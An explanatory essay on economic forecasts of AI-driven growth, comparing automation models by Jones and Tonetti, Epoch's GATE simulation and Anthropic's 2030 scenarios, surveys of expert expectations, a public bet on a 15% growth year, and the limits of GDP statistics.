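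The same thing happens in the ten-task economy. At first, the last task accounts for 10% of spending. If machines produce ten times as much of the other nine and workers don't switch tasks, total output rises 5.3-fold and the last task's share of spending rises to 53%. If machines then increase production of the nine tasks tenfold again, total output rises by only a further 74%, because those tasks had already fallen to less than half of spending. The last task now takes 92% of spending, so further progress in the other nine would add even less.

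Aghion and colleagues show how this can produce steady growth even as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Each newly automated task adds to capital's share of income, while falling prices for the older automated tasks reduce it. In their example, capital's share settles at about a third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of income when hardly any tasks are left to them, because those tasks have become so valuable. The model fits the stable growth and income shares of the twentieth century much better than Zeira's does.

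Growth is steady because the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output per head grows by about x/(1−σ) a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, plus the rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep. If displaced workers cannot move to other tasks, growth from automation is only σ times as large.

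With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, machines have to take over about 1.4% of the remaining human tasks a year to produce growth of 2%. Growth of 20% requires much faster automation:

| σ | Share of remaining tasks that machines must take over each year, if workers move | The same, if workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 11% |

These figures assume that machines are cheap enough for firms to build all they need, and that people get no better at their remaining tasks.

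Growth of 20% is possible in every row. Even at σ = 0, where no task can substitute for another, automating 17% of the remaining tasks a year would be enough if workers moved. Davidson and colleagues prove more generally that automation overcomes bottlenecks if it is fast enough, but whether it will be is an empirical question.

### What automation did for American growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States. They used official data on output, labour and capital for private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming over nearly the same period, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

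No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate this from the literature on each industry. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that the sector needed in some form throughout the period. It then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

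Jones and Tonetti combined this rate with a σ of 0.3. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks should then have raised the effective productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. The official data imply that it rose by 2.3%, so people getting better at particular tasks, and other kinds of progress, explain almost none of the rise. This is more plausible than it seems, because the official data already count better education as an input, and a graduate today with no computer is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

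Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from machines. They improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and accounted for 35% of income on average. Multiplying these two figures and adding the small negative remainder gives about 1.2% a year, the actual rate of TFP growth. The gap between machines and people was at least three points a year in every sector, and 9.5 points in computers.

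They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements to machines would have added little to growth. Automating a task raises productivity gradually, as the machine that now does it improves. The switch itself adds nothing, since a firm switches when the worker and the machine cost the same.

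Much of this depends on the AI tool's dates. If automation was half as fast as the tool estimated, machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Freezing automation removes 57% of TFP growth if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the dating exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

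Some supporting evidence comes from outside the tool. The measured productivity of capital in private business fell by 1.0% a year, even though machines obviously did not get worse. The economist Alwyn Young had earlier found a decline too, using somewhat different data. A model with weak links offers an explanation. If firms spread their capital over more and more tasks, each task has less of it, and the measured productivity of capital falls.

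### Two simulated futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. In this version, new ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research. They run the simulation once with machines improving as they have in private business as a whole, and once with machines everywhere improving as they have in the computer industry.

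If past trends continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. It makes almost no difference before the end of the century whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them.

In this cautious scenario, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, nearly ten times today's rate. This takes so long that the figure has little practical meaning. The figure is also very sensitive to the feedback strength, which is 0.95 here. A strength of 0.90 would give long-run growth of 9%, while a strength of 1 would cause an explosion.

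In a simulation where the whole economy resembles the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, income never becomes infinite, and after the boom growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

Jones's more recent slides, from May 2026, give somewhat higher figures. Growth in the fast scenario rises to 4.7%, then 7.3%, then 13.0%, while growth in the slow scenario still reaches only 3.0%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, dates the 13% to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2 instead of 0.3.

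Jones and Tonetti describe their two scenarios as extremes, with reality likely to be a mixture. The slow one is a reasonable lower case if their measurements are right. The fast one is not an upper limit, because automation could happen faster than it assumes. It starts with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks a year, and at that rate people would still do half of them after 17 years. Anyone who expects AI to do most work within a decade is assuming a rate several times as high.

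### GATE and its 30% of tasks

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous simulation, which links investment in AI to the supply of computing, the efficiency of algorithms, the share of tasks AI can do, and economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the standard version may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

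The model does include weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6. They limit how long the growth could last if automation stopped. At that elasticity, giving 30% of tasks to unlimited machines and moving all workers to the other 70% raises the effective supply of labour about 2.5-fold, equivalent to five years of growth at 20%. GATE's figure is the growth rate of an economy passing quickly through 30% automation with more on the way, not of one that stays at 30%.

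The standard version of the model predicted 23% growth as early as 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely when they wrote in June 2025. They therefore tried three more cautious assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

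GATE's strangest result is that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments at the time, was $500 billion over several years. The model's figure is so high because wages worldwide total about $50 trillion a year, and whoever automates the work could capture much of that. Adding the first two cautious changes reduces the figure only to about 15% of world output.

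Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. They also admit that investors may see problems that the model leaves out, such as expensive robots, future regulation or taxes on unusually high profits. Any of these problems, if real, would also slow growth, so the investment figure is a reason to distrust the model's growth figures. GATE also leaves out some things that would speed up growth, including any rise in TFP.

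### Where the two models differ

| | Jones and Tonetti | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| When a task counts as automated | Machines do it | AI is able to do it |
| Speed of automation | 1.7% or 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Set by AI investment; fast enough for 23% growth in 2027 |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.3 | About 0.6 |
| Investment | 20% of output, on all capital | 24% of world output in 2025, on AI alone |
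| Displaced workers | Move freely | Move freely, or never move in the cautious version |

The two measures of automation have different starting points. Jones and Tonetti count everything machines have taken over during the past century or so, and get 81%. GATE's measure starts from the work people do now. If AI took over 30% of today's human tasks, Jones and Tonetti's measure would rise only from 81% to 87%.

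The gap in σ probably matters less than the speed of automation, which could easily differ by a factor of ten. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the multiplier 1/(1−σ) from 1.4 to 2.5, so the same pace of automation produces less than twice as much growth. Investment matters mainly because it helps to set the speed of automation. An economy that spends a quarter of its output on AI gets machines for the remaining tasks much sooner than one that spends a few per cent.

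Some widely quoted results leave out the movement of workers, which matters most when σ is low. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making software free and unlimited would raise GDP by only about 2%, and that doing the same for all cognitive work would raise it by 18%. For the second figure, they assume that cognitive work earns a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a 19% gain from the article Jones published that summer, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. With that share, a σ of 0.2 gives the same 19%.

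Both calculations hold everything else constant, so the people who used to do cognitive work now add nothing to output. Suppose instead that they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there. With a third of GDP going to cognitive work, a third to physical work and a third to capital, output would rise by 48% instead of 18%. If investors then built new capital to restore the old ratio of capital to output, output would rise to 2.7 times its old level. The real figure would be lower, because lawyers would need years to become electricians and many never would. But 18% is a poor guide to the total gain. If output rose 2.7-fold over twenty years, that would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth.

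### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is almost entirely about speed. The data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns many different tasks could have much effect on them. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work to arrive around 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, which σ, the elasticity of substitution between human tasks, does not describe.

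The evidence for such an early date is thin. It relies on extending trends in computer-based tests, such as METR's measurements of task length, to physical work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may stay with people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which have been in development for more than twenty years since a 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

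Evidence about how AI improves gives more support to the optimists. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves at many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. The power loom improved only weaving, so each further task needed a new machine. If one AI system improves at thousands of tasks together, many could become worth automating within a few years of each other, and a rate of 1.7% a year would be a poor forecast. But the study covers only tasks in which a language model can help, so it cannot show that physical work will follow.

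AI is more flexible than older machines, which is a reason to expect faster automation but not, by itself, a higher σ. The elasticity σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. A patient needs both a diagnosis and nursing care, whether a doctor or a computer makes the diagnosis. How well a machine can replace a person at a given task is a separate matter, and Jones and Tonetti treat that replacement as perfect.

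The value of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review argues for a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ. They reason that firms that replace workers with machines are partly automating new tasks, which is easier than producing with less of an existing task. By that reasoning, GATE's value of 0.6 looks high.

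Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became vastly more plentiful while its share shrank, which is good evidence that σ is below one but hardly narrows down its value. Suppose the economy now uses 1,000 times as much computing per unit of output as in 2000. If computers had taken on no new tasks, a fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.95. With a σ of 0.3 and no new tasks, the share would have fallen practically to zero. So either σ is much higher than 0.3, or new uses for computers offset most of the fall that a low σ would have caused. Their model allows for new uses, but we cannot tell from the share alone which explanation is right.

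Elasticities estimated from past data may also be too low for changes that last decades. Before factory owners changed their layouts to suit electric motors, cheap power would have seemed a poor substitute for anything else. People may similarly reorganise hospitals, schools and courts to need less of whatever remains scarce. Nobody has data on an economy in which most tasks cost almost nothing, so every model here relies on an elasticity measured in ordinary conditions.

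### Checking the work of AI

AI may create a new task, checking its output, that only people can do. The Commonplace (2026) describes a model by Wensu Li and colleagues in which each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. In many settings, it is then cheapest to have AI do part of the job and keep people involved, even when full automation is possible.

Suppose a report takes ten hours to write. AI can draft it in minutes, but a person needs an hour to check the draft. Each person can now complete ten times as many reports, and faster drafting cannot raise that number. If the check took 15 minutes, the limit would be 40 times as many. Extra drafts are useless without checks, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between drafting and checking is close to zero, well below the average for the economy.

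Checking is therefore a lasting weak link only if the time it takes per report stops falling. In many fields there is no obvious reason for it to stop. Programmers already use automatic tests to find faults in code, and one AI system can look for errors in another's work. People can also check a sample instead of everything. A factory inspector who tests one part in a thousand does not slow the factory down much, and can test one in ten thousand once the process has proved reliable.

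Checking only a sample works badly where a single error can be disastrous, or where errors take years to appear, as with the side effects of a new drug. The law may also require a named person to approve each decision, however good the machine is. In these fields, output would eventually grow only as fast as the number of people who can do the checking, and those people would become expensive to hire. But even if every report always needed an hour of human checking, each person's output could still grow by 26% a year for ten years before reaching this limit.

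## Forecasts for the next decade and the statistics so far

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates three possible paths for the American economy, in which GDP growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year by 2030. It assigns them no probabilities. Most other forecasts from 2026 lie between the first two, and statistics cannot yet rule out any of the three.

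### From AI's abilities to GDP

At the core of the model is the same multiplication that Acemoglu used. To a first approximation,

rise in TFP = 0.6 × m × d × a

where m is the share of people's work that AI is able to affect, d is the share of that work on which they use it, and a is the productivity gain where they do, measured as a natural logarithm. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of work by 2030, people use it on 40% of that, and a is 0.45, so TFP rises by about 3%.

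GDP rises by 8.3%, though, because firms also build more machinery. When AI takes over a task completely, computers replace the worker, who looks for another job. The economy then has more capital and nearly as much labour as before. By 2030 the capital stock in the middle scenario is almost 14% larger than without AI, and this extra capital accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in GDP.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
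|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
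| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model's economy would grow by 2% a year, with TFP growth of 1%.

### What the extreme scenario requires

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of what people now do in management, professional, sales and office jobs. These jobs, classed as cognitive work in the model, employ 62% of American workers. By the paper's estimates, AI could affect 14% of all work in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. To reach the extreme scenario's 30% by January 2030, AI's share would have to double every nine or ten months. It would have to double about every 14 months in the substantial scenario and about every 28 months in the modest one.

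The scenario also requires enough investment to make the capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI. In the model, capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the additional capital is worth about two years of GDP, or more than $60 trillion. To build it in three and a half years, the United States would have to invest more than half of its GDP every year on top of its usual investment, or borrow much of the money abroad.

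Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than historical saving rates would allow. They reason that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide finance it. If capital responded a third as strongly, GDP in 2030 would be 21% rather than 32% higher than without AI, and even that would take additional capital worth more than a year of GDP. Chips earn back their cost faster than buildings, so the economy might need less capital than the model assumes, but firms would have to replace the chips sooner. The investment still seems the least believable part of the extreme scenario.

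Other simplifications make the model's growth forecasts too low. It leaves out robots, so AI affects no physical work, and it leaves out most of the ways better AI could speed up research.

The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, has an interest in the subject because it is part of Anthropic, which sells AI. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his recent article. The paper also estimates AI's current reach from how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. But it states every input, and an online version lets readers change them. The labels are more open to question, because calling growth of 15.4% "extreme" and 2.4% "modest" makes 5.4% look like a central forecast, although nobody estimated it as one.

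### What the public and the experts expect

Korinek's team also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They did not ask about economic growth, but estimated it by putting the answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, and the middle half of respondents ranged from about 3% to 10%. Respondents disagreed more about AI itself, with 39% expecting it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030 and 40% thinking it never would.

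People give lower figures when asked about growth directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 survey, covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Baseline forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters were typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The typical employee of an AI company therefore expected AI to add less than one percentage point to annual growth, whereas Amodei has mentioned total growth of 10–15%.

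The median respondent in every group also expected AI to become much more capable by 2030. Either respondents underestimate what their own expectations of AI imply for growth, or they allow for obstacles that the Anthropic model leaves out. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ mainly in their starting beliefs. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady 2% growth needs a lot of evidence to forecast anything else, however impressive the technology.

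The Forecasting Research Institute found similar caution, with about 80% of each group it questioned expecting the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered the $44 trillion figure as a possible result of runaway AI progress. It is roughly 40% above present U.S. GDP, about the same rise as in the extreme scenario. Gad Levanon, an economist, expects growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

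In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a joint statement on AI. According to 中财网's *200经济学家集体警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they warned that AI might become extremely powerful within ten years and cause an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They called for better data and for institutions that would steer AI towards helping people, but proposed no specific policies.

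The statement is weaker support for tenfold growth than it may seem. The Industrial Revolution raised growth in British income per head by about one percentage point. An economist who expects AI to raise American growth from 2% to 4% could still sign the statement.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas, the latter of whom works on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still add more percentage points to growth than the Industrial Revolution did. They make this forecast even though they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and show that an ordinary Solow model produces explosive growth once machines can replace labour.

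In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology grows explosively as a result.

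Automation may not have to cover the whole economy. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, growth passes 15% while people still do 70% of today's work, including all of the physical work. In the simulation by Potlogea and Ho, growth can pass 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. But both results depend on how quickly automation happens, and firms adopt AI more slowly than it improves. In a September talk at Harvard, reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026), Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months. But large companies often keep the information a model needs in separate, protected systems, and AI changes little until they reorganise it. The first condition is therefore right about speed but too strict about how much of the economy must be automated.

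The slow-growing parts of the economy hold down GDP growth more when they take a larger share of spending. If half of all spending goes to goods and services whose output grows by 2% a year, the other half has to grow by 28% for GDP to grow by 15%. If the slow part takes 80% of spending, the rest has to grow by 67%.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, gives more examples of Baumol's cost disease in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, a price cut of more than 20,000-fold. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%. Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, and that the need for light is largely met. If AI makes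 cognitive work just as cheap, that work's share of the economy will shrink too, and people may spend more on trust, relationships and things made by hand.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas similarly predicts the growth of a "relational sector", in which the person providing a service is part of what the customer is paying for. The historical evidence is mixed. Rich people have long spent more than poor people on human performers, and nearly everyone is far richer than in the Middle Ages, yet performers still receive a tiny share of total spending. People kept inventing new things to buy that did not depend on a particular person.

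*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more general reply by separating work that is essential for growth from work that is not. If AI can do every valuable kind of work, the economy eventually automates all of the essential work. People may keep some of the non-essential work, but that work no longer holds back growth, which then depends on how fast computing power expands. This is a good answer to the claim that human services must limit growth forever, but a poor one to Moll and Imas, because it describes the long run and they are discussing the next 10–15 years. Of the five conditions, continued high spending on automated goods seems the hardest to meet in that time.

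The extreme scenario also shows why someone might worry about a lack of buyers. Workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. The best reply is that building machines also creates demand. The additional investment would exceed the rise in GDP, so the economy would run short of savings long before it ran short of customers. But this makes the other half of the condition, that firms invest enough, even harder to satisfy. Weak demand could become a problem later, once investment slowed.

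Cyber attacks would have to do growing damage every year to keep growth low. Suppose the economy would otherwise grow by 20% a year. To hold growth at 10%, attacks would have to destroy about 8% of output in the first year and a further 8% each year after that. A single disaster would reduce the level of output only once. Attacks are more likely to affect growth indirectly, because companies that fear them may refuse to give AI access to their systems, which would slow automation.

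A single year of double-digit growth does not require explosive progress in technology. In the extreme scenario, the general stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The model leaves out most of the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe, so Korinek and colleagues say this research effect is probably a lower bound. They do assume that AI itself improves quickly, and note that this could partly reflect AI systems improving AI. After AI had taken over most cognitive work, growth would stay in double digits only with faster progress from research or robots that could do physical work.

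So Moll and Imas's list is too demanding for one exceptional year, but fairly accurate for a decade of double-digit growth.

### The bet on a 15% year

Moll has bet money with MacAskill on the narrower question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the full terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official American GDP per head is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore does not count. Only humans count towards the population, even if statisticians decide to include AI systems.

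The $60,000 and $240,000 are made up of three separate bets, all at four to one:

| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The bet may have grown since then. In November, EconoTimes cited the economist Arnold Kling's description of it, in which Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, with Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's.

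Growth in the extreme Anthropic scenario would be just fast enough for MacAskill to win his bet on fast growth, and he would collect in 2030. The scenario's 15.4% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to growth of about 16.6% over a year, or roughly 16% per person. If capital responded only a third as strongly as the model assumes, growth would be closer to 11%, and the bet would remain open.

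Neither side of a four-to-one bet necessarily puts the chance at exactly 20%. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but $40,000 would probably matter less to MacAskill, or to his chosen charity, if everyone were quickly getting richer. Someone who accepts these odds on fast growth may therefore believe the chance is well above 20%. An older bet partly avoids this problem by using shares in a stock-market fund instead of dollars. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes this agreement between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, who bet, also at four to one, on whether world output or world energy use would exceed its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043.

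### AI in the growth figures so far

AI has already raised American growth through spending on data centres and equipment. AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a Business Today report cited by EconoTimes. That is a lot for an economy that normally grows by about 2% a year.

AI investment's contribution to GDP growth measures spending, and is weak evidence of whether AI has made anyone more productive. If AI investment rises from 2% to 3.4% of GDP, it adds about 1.4 points to growth that year. If it then stays at 3.4%, it adds almost nothing the next year, even though companies are building as many data centres as before. The contribution is also smaller if companies import the equipment. When a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips, only $40 million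 counts towards American GDP.

Data centres worldwide may require $6.7 trillion of investment, according to the IMF's magazine (2026). This is about a ninth of the additional capital that the extreme scenario needs in the United States alone.

Productivity shows much less sign of AI. As of the September talk that Zhao describes, TFP had not visibly accelerated and unemployment was low, at 4.1%. In July, Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics, saw almost no evidence that AI had raised productivity, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026).

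Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees and argues that a productivity boom began in 2025. Part of his evidence is that statisticians later cut their estimate of that year's job growth by about 403,000 while output remained strong. If fewer workers produced the same output, productivity was higher. But 403,000 jobs are only about a quarter of 1% of American employment, so the revision adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in output per worker. The revision also doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

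Based on the Anthropic model's estimates for mid-2026, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35, or 0.3%, since 2024. Over two years, that is about 0.15 percentage points a year, far too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The main reason is limited use. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys in which 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. These firms employed 32% of workers, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. Most of the firms using AI did so for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Steam and electricity took decades to spread, so low use now is weak evidence against a large effect later.

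McCrory expects AI to add a good deal more to labour productivity growth, 1.8 percentage points a year over ten years, based on records of Claude's use. This would raise American growth well above the Congressional Budget Office's long-run forecast of 1.7%, but leave it far below 15%.

### What GDP misses

Companies that adopt AI often have to reorganise first. They pay people to sort out data, redesign jobs and test new systems. This work is an investment, but GDP mostly does not count it as one, so measured productivity can fall at first and then rise sharply. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

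Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend one year reorganising the firm. Output drops to 95, and productivity seems to have fallen by 5%. The next year all 100 do their normal work and, thanks to the new system, produce 110 units. Productivity seems to have risen by 16%, although the true gain from the reorganisation is 10%. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth during the reorganisation and overstate it afterwards.

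McCrory uses the J-curve to explain why better AI has not yet shown up in productivity. This is plausible, and a good reason not to conclude from flat figures that AI is useless. But the J-curve could not hide explosive growth. For an economy growing by 15% to appear to grow by 2%, firms would have to move a further 11% of output into unmeasured reorganisation within a year. It is also too easy to repeat this explanation every year. The explanation is wrong if firms stop increasing their spending on reorganisation and productivity still does not pick up.

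Accounting rules cause similar problems. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training models, improving data and building applications as a running expense. If they recorded it as investment, it would add to GDP. The article concludes that GDP understates AI's wider benefits but overstates its immediate contribution, because GDP includes the huge spending on buildings and equipment.

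Free services can even lower GDP at first. If a tenant uses a free AI program to write a letter that a lawyer would have written for $200, GDP is $200 lower until the tenant spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home because GDP doesn't count most of it.

Falling prices can also lead statisticians to understate growth, unless they adjust for quality as they do with computers. If AI services made up 0.5% of GDP and their quality doubled in a year, ignoring the improvement would understate growth by about half a percentage point.

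These gaps could easily hide an effect of one or two points. They also favour Moll in the bet, because its outcome depends on official GDP alone.

### What the data could show by the early 2030s

The three Anthropic scenarios begin from the same figures and hardly differ before 2028. They should diverge in AI's share of work sooner than in GDP. On the model's curves, AI would do about 2% of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and between 7% and 8% in the extreme one. Researchers could estimate this share from surveys of workers and from records of AI use, although the records belong to the companies that sell AI.

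TFP growth is a better guide than GDP growth alone. A construction boom could raise GDP growth for a few years without any gain in productivity, and a collapse in AI investment could lower it while the technology kept improving. TFP growth of 5% or more for several years, with AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work, would be strong evidence for the fast-growth view. A fall in labour's share of income from 60% towards 45% would also be strong evidence, especially if pay in physical jobs was rising much faster than pay in office jobs.

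Data on AI spending would help test the argument about demand. If AI kept getting cheaper and people bought so much more of it that its share of GDP still rose, Coyle's comparison with electricity would look wrong. A small and shrinking share would support Coyle, Moll and Imas if nearly every firm used AI. If AI's effect were at the modest end of the forecasts, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains, it would be hard to see in the economic data at all and would resemble that of the internet.

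Growth of 4–5% in 2031 would be the hardest result to interpret. Moll would almost certainly win the bet, and the forecast for the next 10–15 years would look very good. But if AI's share of work was still doubling every year, much faster growth could follow within a few years. If that share had levelled off, the test would be whether growth fell back towards 2%, as it should after a level effect, or stayed high.
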